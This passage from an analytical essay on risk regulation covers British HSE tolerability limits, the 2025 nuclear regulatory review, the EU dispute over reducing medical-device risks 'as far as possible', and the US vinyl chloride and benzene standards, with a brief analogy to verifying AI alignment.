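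HSE also justifies keeping the ban in modern law on the ground that industry has adopted alternatives, so the effort needed to control 2-naphthylamine would be disproportionate. This makes cost relevant again, and suggests that the ban was fairly cheap to maintain. It doesn't show that the authorities would have banned a substance that industry could not replace.

The other historical example is raw lead in pottery glazes, which poisoned workers. Manufacturers developed glazes that contained less lead or released less of it. Once these were accepted good practice, the law made them compulsory. This banned a dangerous method, but the potteries continued to operate.

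Public concern can also result in a ban. The Control of Lead at Work Regulations 1998 prohibit employers from giving certain jobs in lead smelting, lead refining and battery manufacture to anyone under 18 or to women of reproductive capacity. Other adults may do these jobs. Evidence that lead is more dangerous to a foetus than to an adult also supported the ban for women.

HSE says it would also refuse to license an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. In an RBMK, cooling water that turns to steam can speed up the nuclear reaction. The reactor then produces more heat, which turns more water to steam, and the reaction can run away. HSE objects to this feature of the design, so it doesn't need to estimate how often an accident would happen. But an operator would still be free to build another type of reactor.

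HSE says bans of either kind are "relatively rare" because technology can now control most risks and stricter regulation can often reassure the public. In all its examples, industry could carry on with a different chemical, glaze, workforce or reactor.

### When nobody can estimate the risk

A numerical limit on risk is of little use if nobody knows how large the risk is. HSE distinguishes ignorance, where people have not recognised something that affects the danger, from uncertainty, where they have recognised it but cannot say precisely how likely or how bad the harm would be. It addresses ignorance by consulting widely and publishing its reasoning early, so that others can point out what it has missed.

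Uncertainty has several sources. Data may be sparse, in which case statisticians can state the margin of error. A system may be so sensitive to its starting conditions that nobody can predict its behaviour. According to HSE, the hardest problems arise when there are rival models of how the harm would come about and nobody can test them rigorously. HSE then has to rely on expert judgement, and confidence in the result depends on how it chose the experts and dealt with their biases. A developer who cannot verify alignment has much the same problem, since several hypotheses about a system's aims may predict the same test results.

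In such cases HSE may invoke the precautionary principle. In the United Nations wording that HSE quotes, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. HSE may invoke the principle because there is a plausible theory of how the harm might happen, or because the activity resembles others known to be dangerous.

The regulator then constructs a credible scenario and treats it as the risk. Depending on the level of uncertainty, the scenario can range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. For example, HSE may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and require very strict controls. It also refuses to treat "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk", although it accepts that finding nothing after a long and thorough search may be some evidence that there is no risk.

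HSE says it requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It also presumes that an activity should not be allowed "simply because measures are available to control the risks it entails", particularly when estimates of those risks are very uncertain. If the benefits cannot justify the risks, HSE will consider a ban.

HSE's method allows an argument that an activity could be intolerable because nobody knows how dangerous it is. If the worst credible scenario is a disaster, and nobody can be confident that the controls would prevent it, the activity seems to meet the test that HSE applied to 2-naphthylamine.

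The operator could reply that the test also requires the risk to be high. HSE had evidence that the risk from 2-naphthylamine was high, whereas a high risk in a scenario is only an assumption. HSE itself objects that equity-based limits lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. The operator might therefore accept that uncertainty justifies stricter controls, but deny that it justifies a ban. HSE's document does not settle the matter, because much depends on which scenario the regulator considers credible, and HSE leaves that to judgement.

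### Limits with legal force

A limit on the risk of death is hard to enforce partly because inspectors cannot observe the risk. Suppose a firm has 50 workers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a year. It would average one death every 20 years, and has about a 60% chance of getting through a decade without any. A record without deaths is therefore weak evidence that a firm is under the limit. British law has firmer rules where inspectors can see or measure a breach.

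A prohibition notice under section 22 of the 1974 Act requires a risk of serious personal injury, but the section sets no minimum probability for that risk. The notice can stop the work until the employer has corrected the problem, and ignoring it is a criminal offence.

A notice can therefore stop work whose risk is far below HSE's limit. A worker who uses an unguarded machine for ten minutes adds very little to his yearly risk of death, but HSE expects the guard to be in place however short the job. Once the employer fits the guard, work can resume. If a danger remains after the employer has taken every known precaution, an appeal against the notice may succeed.

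*John Summers & Sons Ltd v Frost* (1955) concerned a stricter duty. The Factories Act 1937 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, without the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable". A worker had injured his thumb on a power-driven grinding wheel, and his employer argued that nobody could grind anything on a completely fenced wheel. The House of Lords held that the duty applied even if the fence made the machine unusable.

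Read literally, the decision left employers to choose between breaking the law and giving up a common tool. Ministers later made special regulations for abrasive wheels so that factories could use them lawfully. An absolute duty can therefore unintentionally rule out an activity, but the government can relax the duty when an industry depends on that activity.

Limits on exposure to harmful substances avoid this conflict in another way. When HSE wrote its 2001 document, employers could not lawfully expose workers to more than the "maximum exposure limit" for substances such as carcinogens, and had to reduce exposure below it as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE placed these limits on the boundary of the unacceptable region, but set each one at a level that was reasonably practicable for the activity where exposure was hardest to control. Every industry should therefore have been able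 to comply, and the limit prohibited only exposure that employers could reasonably have prevented.

HSE still doubts that stricter numerical limits would help much in some cases. Gordons' *HSE publishes asbestos control limit review* reports that HSE found no clear evidence for lowering the British asbestos limit of 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air. HSE thought that training, site discipline and enforcement would reduce exposure more, and noted that lower concentrations are difficult to measure.

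The radiation dose limits come closest to giving HSE's 1-in-1,000 figure the force of law. On the standard model that Fingleton describes, each millisievert adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. The yearly limit for workers is 20 millisieverts, which adds 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The public limit of 1 millisievert adds 1 in 20,000. The law can enforce these limits because a dose, unlike a worker's risk of death, can be measured directly with a badge.

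Britain also has a numerical test for where a nuclear power station may be built, which Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes as pass or fail. ONR counts the people living within 30 kilometres of the site and gives more weight to those closer in, because they would receive a larger dose in an accident. It divides the area into twelve slices. In unweighted terms, the limit is 5,000 people per square kilometre in any slice and 1,000 in any full circle around the site. The government kept this test in the national policy that took effect in December 2025, although Fingleton had recommended revising it to reflect the safety of modern reactors.

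Dutch law limits the risk of death at homes near hazardous plants to 1 in a million a year. In Britain, HSE instead advises planning authorities on new homes. It says it normally advises against significant housing developments where the risk is more than 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million. In between, it considers how many people would live there and how vulnerable they are. A site with a risk of 5 in a million might therefore get permission in Britain, but would exceed the Dutch limit.

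People who already live near a British plant have less protection than those who might move in. HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, ten times the level at which it advises against new housing and a hundred times the Dutch limit. HSE says it is stricter about new housing because refusing permission for unbuilt homes is relatively inexpensive, while making an existing site safer can cost a great deal.

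### The Nuclear Regulatory Review of 2025

In 2025 the Prime Minister asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to find ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. Its November report made 47 recommendations. Fingleton accepts that the British nuclear industry has an excellent safety record, but argues that excessive caution has helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects.

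His main numerical complaint is about the bottom of HSE's triangle. ONR divided the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year by the 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert (1,000 millisieverts) in the standard model. This gave a dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, which ONR adopted as its basic safety objective for people living near a nuclear site. An average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

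Defenders of the objective say that it is only the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more. Fingleton replies that operators and inspectors treat it as a target. During its British design assessment, one reactor developer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this is typical, operators are spending heavily to reach a number that HSE intended as the point where concern ends.

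Fingleton wants the government to define which risks are tolerable, because he regards this as a judgement about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. Regulators would apply the definition, and ministers would direct them to presume that any risk in the broadly acceptable region was already as low as reasonably practicable, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" to think otherwise. In most cases this would end the duty to reduce a risk once it reached that region.

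Fingleton also recommends replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. He relies partly on *Baker v Quantum*, saying that Lord Mance called "gross disproportion" an unjustified gloss, but Lord Mance was discussing "substantial disproportion". Fingleton's claim that other countries do not use gross disproportion is too broad, since Australia's model safety law requires duty holders to consider whether the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

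Under the proposed test, regulators would consider the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any official policy. They would also consider whether the measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place". This last factor bears on whether the British duty can ever require an operator to stop, because it would make the loss of the activity an explicit consideration against the measure. The proposal does not say how much weight that loss should have.

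In the same month, the government published nine "ways of working" principles, drawn up with the industry and its regulators. They encourage early discussion, clear communication and flexibility about how operators demonstrate compliance. One aim is to agree when "enough evidence is enough". The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) states that the principles impose no new requirements, so they leave both the legal duty and the limits unchanged.

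The UK government's formal response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), was published in March 2026. It accepted "the principle" of all 47 recommendations but did not adopt every detail. Fingleton had wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate", but the government promised to define it in legislation. It planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise the change by the end of the year, while maintaining the existing level of protection. Until such legislation takes effect, the courts decide what the test means.

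The government also decided to appoint an independent panel to advise on how the nuclear industry should apply HSE's terms, with a report due by June 2026. It ruled out revising the legal dose limits or HSE's framework itself. Other planned legislation would require ONR to consider national security, climate and economic growth, and would create a commission to settle disagreements between regulators. The government aimed to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, if parliamentary time allowed. The Dalton Nuclear Institute's *A radical reset* criticised the government for giving little detail about how it would carry out the reforms.

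*A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) asks how much the changes might reduce regulatory independence. Fingleton has a reasonable case that elected ministers should decide what society will tolerate, but those ministers also want more nuclear power stations and may be tempted to set the standard at whatever level lets them build. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, welcomed the plan and called ONR an "enabling regulator", according to Business News Wales' *Plan to Overhaul Nuclear System 'Will Speed up Building'*.

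The Adam Smith Institute argues in *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* that the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable should be scrapped. It argues that regulators take the blame if they approve a design that fails, but bear none of the cost when they demand another change. It says that France and Finland built reactors similar to those at Hinkley Point C for 27% and 53% less. The duty may explain only part of that gap. The UK government also blames the 22 years between the completion of Sizewell B and the start of work at Hinkley Point, during which Britain lost much of its skilled workforce.

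HSE is reviewing the guidelines on reasonable practicability that it issued to its inspectors in 2001. It is also republishing the tolerability framework as web pages, but said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

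## The European dispute over reducing medical device risks "as far as possible"

Makers of medical devices sort risks into three regions much like HSE's, but for many years each company set the boundaries itself. They follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard that covers products as varied as catheters, pacemakers and software for patient data. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued it in 2000 and revised it in 2007 and 2019.

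In 2010 the European Commission formally disputed whether following the standard was enough to comply with European law. The standard let a company stop reducing a risk when the next measure would cost too much, but the law required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible".

### What the 2007 edition allowed

Under the 2007 edition, which the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) reproduces, the manufacturer lists a device's hazards, both in normal use and when something goes wrong. It estimates each risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, compares the estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk, and reduces any risk that does not meet them. For a catheter that is unsafe to reuse, the best measure is a design that destroys itself after use, the second best is an obvious sign that it has been used, and the last is a warning on the label.

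The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable. According to its Annex D, "That decision is left to the manufacturer". The manufacturer's top management writes a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of regulations, other standards, accepted good practice and the known concerns of the people affected.

Annex D.8 offers an optional method for risks that are neither negligible nor unacceptable, which is to make them as low as reasonably practicable. It divides practicability into two parts. Technical practicability is the ability to reduce a risk regardless of cost. A measure may fail this test if it defeats its own purpose, such as adding so many alarms that they confuse staff. Economic practicability is the ability to reduce a risk without making the device "an unsound economic proposition". The annex's example of a measure that may fail this second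 test is duplicating every critical component in a defibrillator.

Economic practicability is closer to the American duty to do what is feasible than to the British test of gross disproportion, under which it does not matter whether a project can survive the cost. The annex allows manufacturers to consider cost because patients may lose a treatment or a diagnosis if safety measures make a device too expensive. But it also says that manufacturers should not use economic practicability to justify accepting unnecessary risk, and should normally reduce a risk close to their upper limit "even at considerable cost".

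If a risk still exceeded that upper limit after every practicable measure, the manufacturer generally had to abandon the design unless the device's medical benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The 2007 edition therefore applied a benefit-risk test only to risks that failed the manufacturer's own criteria, so a company with lenient criteria might never have to use it.

### How a standard gives legal protection

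The main European law on devices at the time was *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices*, which remained in force until May 2021. It set out broad "essential requirements" and left much of the technical detail to standards.

CEN, a European standards body, prepares such standards under a mandate from the Commission. A standard is called harmonised once the EU's Official Journal lists it and at least one member state has adopted it. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. Notified bodies, the certification organisations that assess whether devices comply with the law, can then start by assuming that the manufacturer has met those requirements.

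The presumption makes compliance simpler and more predictable. But if a standard demands less than the law, the presumption also protects manufacturers who meet only the standard. Each European edition of ISO 14971 was therefore meant to have an annex explaining how far the presumption went. In Pharma IQ's *What Does Annex Z of EN/ISO 14971*, an interview with two industry managers, Dave Osborn of Philips says that everyone in 2001 understood the standard to fulfil the directive's obligations.

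The Commission's objection in November 2010 ended that understanding. The objection covered 11 standards, according to Chuck Sidebottom of the device maker Medtronic, the other manager in the interview. In *14971 and AFAP*, a post on a forum for regulatory professionals, O'Leary (2023) traces the case against ISO 14971 to a complaint by Sweden.

Osborn blames the dispute on a reorganisation that moved responsibility for medical devices from the Commission's enterprise department to its consumer affairs department. He says the new officials read the old wording differently. This may explain why the dispute began when it did, but it doesn't show which reading was correct.

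### The seven deviations

CEN responded in 2012 with a new European edition that left ISO's text unchanged but added three annexes comparing that text with the three European directives on medical devices. The British version, BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012), contains all three. The annexes for general devices and for laboratory tests each list seven "content deviations", or points where the standard differed from the law or might appear to. The annex for active implants such as pacemakers lists four.

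**Negligible risks.** The standard let manufacturers disregard risks as small as the everyday ones people tolerate. According to the annexes, the directive requires manufacturers to reduce all risks as much as possible, "regardless of their dimension", and to weigh them together against the device's benefit. This requirement makes sense because small risks add up. If a device has 200 independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, the total risk is about 1 in 5,000. The British duty also has no lower cut-off.

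The standard appeared to let manufacturers choose their own threshold for acceptable risk and weigh only the risks above it against the benefits. According to the annexes, the directive requires manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible and weigh them all against the benefits, even those they consider acceptable. A manufacturer therefore "may not apply any criteria of risk acceptability" before doing both.

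Suppose a company accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious burn per use, and its device has a 1-in-2,000 chance. A simple guard would halve that risk. Under the standard, the company could leave the guard off because the device already meets the company's criterion. Under the directive, as the annexes interpret it, the company must fit the guard and then weigh the remaining risk of burns against the device's benefit.

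**Economic considerations.** The annexes say that "as low as reasonably practicable" allows some economic considerations, but that the directive's requirement for manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" does not. They conclude that neither manufacturers nor notified bodies may use cost as a reason to stop reducing a risk.

The annexes claim that the directive leaves no room for cost because the words "as far as possible" do not mention it. This is the weak point in their argument, because one of the directive's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) says that anyone applying a reference to "minimizing" or "reducing" risk must take "technical and economical considerations" into account. These considerations must be consistent with protecting health and safety to a high standard. The annexes do not discuss this recital.

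The Commission could answer that a recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its requirements, and that this one allows only economic considerations compatible with a high level of protection. That would be a reasonable ground for preventing a manufacturer from ending risk reduction merely to protect its profits, but it is harder to see how it justifies excluding cost altogether. Unlike the preamble in the workplace safety case, which supported the Commission's argument against weighing cost, the preamble in this dispute supported weighing it.

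The other deviations concern how manufacturers apply the process:

- Manufacturers must carry out a benefit-risk analysis in every case, including when the risks meet their own criteria.
- They must use design, protective measures and information together, and may not stop after one of them has made the risk acceptable, unless adding the others would not improve safety.
- They must follow the directive's wording on safe design and construction, which is more precise than the standard's.
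- They may not count information given to users as reducing the risk. A warning that a surface becomes hot does not make it any cooler.

### The search for a stopping point

Sidebottom said that, on one reading of the annexes, almost no medical device on the European market met the requirements. Yet people were safely using millions of devices every day, so he thought the answer must lie between the extremes. BONEZONE's *How Far is "Possible" for Risk Management?* notes that companies selling worldwide also faced two sets of expectations, because regulators in the United States and Canada recognised the 2007 edition.

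In October 2014, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* proposed a compromise. The group complained that, under a strict reading of "as far as possible", manufacturers did not know "where to stop in reducing risk" before they could sell a product. It warned that patients might lose access to safe and affordable devices. It also relied on the recital about economic considerations, which had been in the directive from the start.

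The complaint was somewhat overstated, because the annexes let a manufacturer stop adding types of control when another type would not improve safety. But on a strict reading, a manufacturer would still have to add an expensive component that prevented only one injury in ten million uses.

The group proposed a rule that let manufacturers stop reducing risk earlier. A risk was acceptable if death or a serious deterioration in health was unlikely. Otherwise, the manufacturer had to reduce the risk to a documented end-point, preferably one from a harmonised standard for that type of device. If no such standard existed, the manufacturer could use another recognised standard or publication or, failing that, set its own criteria from past data, best medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop when further measures would not improve safety. If it could not reduce the risk to an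 acceptable level, it had to show that the medical benefit outweighed the remaining risk. Every device also needed an overall benefit-risk analysis.

For example, electrosurgery uses a high-frequency current, which can burn the patient if staff attach an electrode badly. Meeting a product standard makes these burns less likely but does not eliminate them. Under the group's rule, a manufacturer who met that standard would not normally have to reduce the risk further, even if a more expensive electrode would prevent a few more burns.

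The group achieved this partly by reinterpreting "risk" in the directives to mean what ISO 14971 calls "unacceptable risk". Under that interpretation, a manufacturer first decides which risks are acceptable and only has to reduce the others, which the annexes had said the directive did not allow. The group pointed out that the directives use "risk" loosely, sometimes to mean a hazard or a hazardous situation. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but neither term means an unacceptable risk.

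The group wrote that companies must not trade safety against "business perspectives", but also that economic considerations "will always be relevant". In practice, it required manufacturers to document where they stopped reducing risk and why. Cost could still influence the end-points, because the committees that write product standards are unlikely to demand measures that nobody can afford.

Although the paper appeared in the name of the notified bodies, 12 of the 18 members of its working group came from manufacturers or their trade associations. According to the paper, the Commission did not accept it. The paper still set out for manufacturers what notified bodies would look for in audits, including evidence of how manufacturers had addressed the gaps between the standard and the directives.

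### How the 2017 Regulation changed the rule

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, which kept the phrase "as far as possible" but defined it. Section 2 of the Regulation's Annex I, as quoted by O'Leary, defines it as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". So a manufacturer does not have to add an alarm that would distract a surgeon, or weaken a device until it no longer treats the patient. The Commission later used "as far as possible" in its draft AI Act.

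Section 8 requires the manufacturer to minimise all known and foreseeable risks and undesirable side-effects, which must also be acceptable "when weighed against the evaluated benefits to the patient and/or user". They must be acceptable even if the manufacturer has reduced every risk as far as possible. Section 8 therefore adds to section 2's duty to reduce risk a limit that depends on the device's benefits.

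The definition gives manufacturers a stopping point for risk reduction that doesn't depend on their finances. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from the British standards and certification organisation, tells them to keep adding controls until another control would either not reduce the risk further or harm the benefit-risk ratio.

Cost still has some relevance. Section 8 weighs risks against benefits to patients and users, so the manufacturer's profit is irrelevant. But a manufacturer might argue that a safety measure would reduce a device's benefit to patients as a group if it made the device too expensive for hospitals. Section 8 gives this argument little support, since it refers to benefits from the device's performance "during normal conditions of use", and a higher price does not change how the device performs. BSI says that a device's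 cost may also affect the evidence about what counts as the state of the art, but that cost does not justify accepting unnecessary risk.

### The standard since 2019

ISO published the third edition in December 2019. It removed Annex D, which BSI says had caused much of the conflict with the directives. The edition still leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the manufacturer's policy. A note lists three possible approaches to reducing risk: as low as reasonably practicable, as low as reasonably achievable, or as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio.

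A European amendment of 2021 largely removes that choice for products sold in the EU. According to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*, the amendment left the technical content unchanged but added annexes linking the standard to the new law. The annexes require a manufacturer's policy to ensure that its criteria for acceptable risk comply with the Regulation's safety requirements. O'Leary concludes that manufacturers have three options outside the EU but, in practice, only one inside it.

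van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, reports that the amended standard is now harmonised and that no content deviations remain. He works for Philips and was a member of the 2014 working group. In his view, the Regulation moved towards the standard more than the standard moved towards the Regulation. He also says that manufacturers can take their end-points for "as far as possible" from international standards with state-of-the-art technical solutions, much as the working group had proposed.

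O'Leary complains that the Regulation words its duties to reduce risk inconsistently, and that "inconsistency and confusion still predominate in the EU". But he also says that most notified bodies apply sections 2 and 8, so the inconsistency may matter less in practice.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the Regulation. The European Parliament (2025) summarises the proposal as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. It would not change the definition in section 2 or the test in section 8. In Annex I, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would change only the parts on particles released into the body, materials of biological origin, information technology and labelling. The revised rule on particles would still require manufacturers to reduce the risks "as far as possible". Parliament and the Council must agree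 to the proposal before it becomes law.

### One device under three tests

The defibrillator in the old Annex D can show how the tests differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company plans to implant a new model in 10,000 patients with a dangerous heart condition. Over the life of the devices, 300 patients would be saved when the device corrected a fatal heart rhythm, but 40 would die because an electrical fault made it shock a heart that was beating normally.

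Engineers can duplicate the critical components so that the device delivers a shock only when both sets agree. This would reduce deaths from 40 to 10 without affecting the number of patients saved. It would add €6,000 to the cost of each device, or €60 million in total, which is €2 million per death prevented. No other measure is known.

**Economic practicability.** The company calculates that hospitals would not buy the device at the higher price. Under the 2007 edition, it could argue that duplication would make the device an unsound economic proposition. If 40 deaths in 10,000 patients were well within its own criteria, it could sell the device without the duplicate components. The British test might well require them, since €2 million for each death prevented is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate.

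Under the Commission's reading of the directive, the company must duplicate the components whatever they cost. If hospitals then refuse to pay the higher price, the company may withdraw the device, so a duty that ignores cost can drive a product off the market. If hospitals do pay, the company has complied even though ten patients will still die, because no further measure exists to reduce the risk.

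**Benefit against risk.** The 10 deaths are probably acceptable in return for 300 lives saved, unless another treatment would save as many people with less danger. Suppose the company also wants to sell the device to patients with a milder condition, for whom it would save only 8 in every 10,000 and still kill 10. The device would do more harm than good in this group, so the company could not lawfully sell it for them under section 8.

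The device passes both of the other tests for patients with the milder condition, because the company has already installed every known safety measure and neither test depends on whether patients gain enough to justify the remaining risk. Only the benefit-risk test can keep the device off the market.

The benefit-risk test does not set a maximum risk, however. Ten deaths in 10,000 are acceptable for one group of patients but not for another, and a very beneficial device could pass while killing far more than 10 in 10,000. HSE's limit for workers, by contrast, is the same whatever the factory makes.

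The word "ratio" can also mislead. Suppose the engineers discover that making the device wait longer before each shock would reduce the deaths it causes from 10 to 5, but would also reduce the number of people it saves from 300 to 270. The ratio of lives saved to deaths would improve from 30 to 54, but the number of lives saved minus deaths would fall from 290 to 265. If "ratio" is read arithmetically, section 2 would require this change even though 25 more people would die. A sensible regulator would look at the total effect on patients, but the definition does not specify this.

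### When the evidence is incomplete

These calculations assume that somebody knows how many patients the device will save and kill. The 2007 edition also covered cases where nobody could estimate the probability of harm. The manufacturer then had to list the possible consequences and still set criteria for accepting the risk. Annex D said that such risks would "normally" call for making them as low as reasonably practicable, so manufacturers relied more on a duty to reduce risk when they could not estimate its probability.

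The benefit-risk test in the same edition put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, because a risk remained unacceptable unless the evidence supported the conclusion that the benefits outweighed it. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to demonstrate compliance, and BSI says that notified bodies must verify that the benefit-risk analysis is adequate. The test therefore works much like a proof condition, since a manufacturer with no evidence about a serious risk should fail it.

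But the evidence does not have to be complete. The 2007 edition discusses cochlear implants, which restore some hearing and are meant to stay in the body for life. Manufacturers can run accelerated tests for particular faults, but they cannot practically test a component for several decades before selling it. The standard lets them weigh the hope of better hearing against a risk that includes failures they cannot rule out, considering how reliable their estimates are. It accepts that the benefit will outweigh the risk only in some cases.

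## Vinyl chloride under two American statutes

In the 1970s, two American agencies had to decide how much vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas, chemical plant workers and families living nearby could be made to breathe. Nobody could tell the agencies what dose was safe, or whether a safe dose existed. Unlike a patient who accepts an implant with unknown long-term faults, these people got no comparable benefit from taking the risk.

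Manufacturers use vinyl chloride, a gas, to make PVC, the plastic in pipes and flooring. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulated the gas inside the plants under a law that required protection "to the extent feasible". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated emissions to the outside air under a law that required "an ample margin of safety". OSHA's law imposes a duty to reduce risk. EPA interpreted its own law the same way until 1987, when a court ruled that the law also set a limit on acceptable risk.

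### The deaths in Louisville

In September 1971 a man who had worked for 15 years at B. F. Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, died of angiosarcoma of the liver. This cancer is almost always fatal, and only 20 to 30 Americans a year develop it. Two more men from the plant had died of it by the end of 1973, and the plant's doctor noticed the connection. By May 1974 the industry had reported 13 deaths.

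Clark (1975), in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, lists the many warnings manufacturers had received and calls the industry's record "a course of continued procrastination". In 1961 Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) after its scientists found liver damage in animals at 100 ppm, but the rest of the industry kept to 500. University of Michigan researchers recommended 50 ppm again in 1970. By January 1973 manufacturers knew that European experimenters had found tumours in rats at 250 ppm, but they withheld this from the government's research institute until July.

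OSHA imposed an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April 1974. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry's trade association reported angiosarcoma in mice exposed to that level. None of the doctors and scientists who testified at OSHA's hearings could identify a safe exposure. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, which was about the lowest concentration that simple instruments could detect.

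### "To the extent feasible"

Section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA, when it regulates a toxic substance, to choose the standard that best ensures that no employee will suffer "material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA must do this only "to the extent feasible", a limit Congress added after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original wording could close every business in the nation.

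Lawyers call this the feasibility principle. A standard must be technologically feasible, meaning the industry can develop or install the equipment to meet it, and economically feasible, meaning the industry as a whole will survive the expense, although individual firms may not.

An employer who exceeds the fixed limit of 1 ppm breaks the law. But OSHA sets such limits according to what industry can achieve, and does not have to decide how many deaths would be too many. The 1974 rule also let production continue if the air was still above 1 ppm after employers had used ventilation, sealed equipment and safer working methods as far as feasible, but they then had to give workers respirators.

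The manufacturers told the court that they could never reach 1 ppm by engineering. They relied on the Snell Report, a consultant's study commissioned by OSHA's parent department. Its engineers considered levels below 2 to 5 ppm uncertain or infeasible for plants making vinyl chloride, and levels below 10 to 15 ppm uncertain or infeasible for plants turning it into PVC. They expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise about 4% if the plants making it went down to 2 to 5 ppm, but about 72% if those plants went down to the lowest detectable level. A Hooker Chemical representative said the company could not meet the proposed standard and keep its plants running, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, an advocacy group's collection of such predictions.

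OSHA accepted that the plants would not reach 1 ppm for every job in the near future, but expected them to reach it "for most job classifications most of the time". It also argued that nobody could know the lowest achievable level, because no manufacturer had yet tried all the available controls. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within a few months.

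Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice sitting with two district judges, upheld the limit in January 1975. He wrote that the manufacturers "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm limit and then improved their plants within weeks. Some companies still sent workers inside the reactors to chip plastic off the walls, while others cleaned theirs with machines or high-pressure water. Clark held that OSHA may set a standard that forces an industry to develop new technology. He also relied heavily on respirators, which were awkward but effective, and noted that OSHA could amend the standard if companies proved they could not comply.

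Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) supported the limit but criticised Clark's reasoning, which gave very little attention to the question that all the parties considered central. It argued that shutting down an entire industry might well be better than exposing workers to a carcinogen, but that a court should do so only with full knowledge of the consequences. One observer who sympathised with OSHA doubted that the judges' support would make the standard any easier for the industry to meet.

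### What compliance cost

The industry complied within about 18 months and spent between $228 million and $278 million, roughly a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultant had estimated. OSHA had expected most of the improvements, such as sealing leaks and automating the process. But within a year a company had also commercialised a new way of stripping leftover gas out of the plastic, which made production safer and more efficient. Costs rose and the industry lost a little capacity, but it showed little sign of financial strain.

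This is good reason to doubt a regulated industry's claim that a standard is impossible to meet, even when an independent consultant supports the claim, but it doesn't show that regulators can always force the technology they need. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre, partly because it expected smelters recycling old batteries to adopt new processes. By early 1994 those processes had made no headway, and the one American smelter that had installed one of them had gone bankrupt. Lead levels in most plants were still well above the limit. The smelters stayed open, relying on respirators and better hygiene.

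The two industries show what happens under a feasibility duty when a forecast is wrong. Workers get the protection if a measure turns out to be cheaper than expected, but if it turns out not to work, they bear whatever risk a respirator doesn't remove.

### A significant risk comes first

OSHA then applied the same approach to benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia in workers exposed to high concentrations, often hundreds of parts per million. There was little evidence about exposure at the existing limit of 10 ppm. OSHA's policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that would not threaten the industry's survival. In 1978 it set the benzene limit at 1 ppm.

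In the *Benzene* case of 1980, the US Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that before OSHA considers what is feasible, it must find that workers face a "significant risk" and that the new standard would reduce it. OSHA had not made that finding. Stevens reasoned that the Act permits only standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment, and that a workplace is not unsafe merely because it carries some risk.

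Stevens gave OSHA the burden of proving that exposure at 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk. Industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, and he feared that without this burden, OSHA's policy would give the agency enormous power to regulate each of them, limited only by feasibility.

He gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. OSHA has since used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as its benchmark for significance.

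The benzene figures were close to that benchmark. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at existing levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a risk of at most 1 in 90,000 per worker each year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Stevens did not say whether this risk was significant, but he faulted OSHA for not addressing the question.

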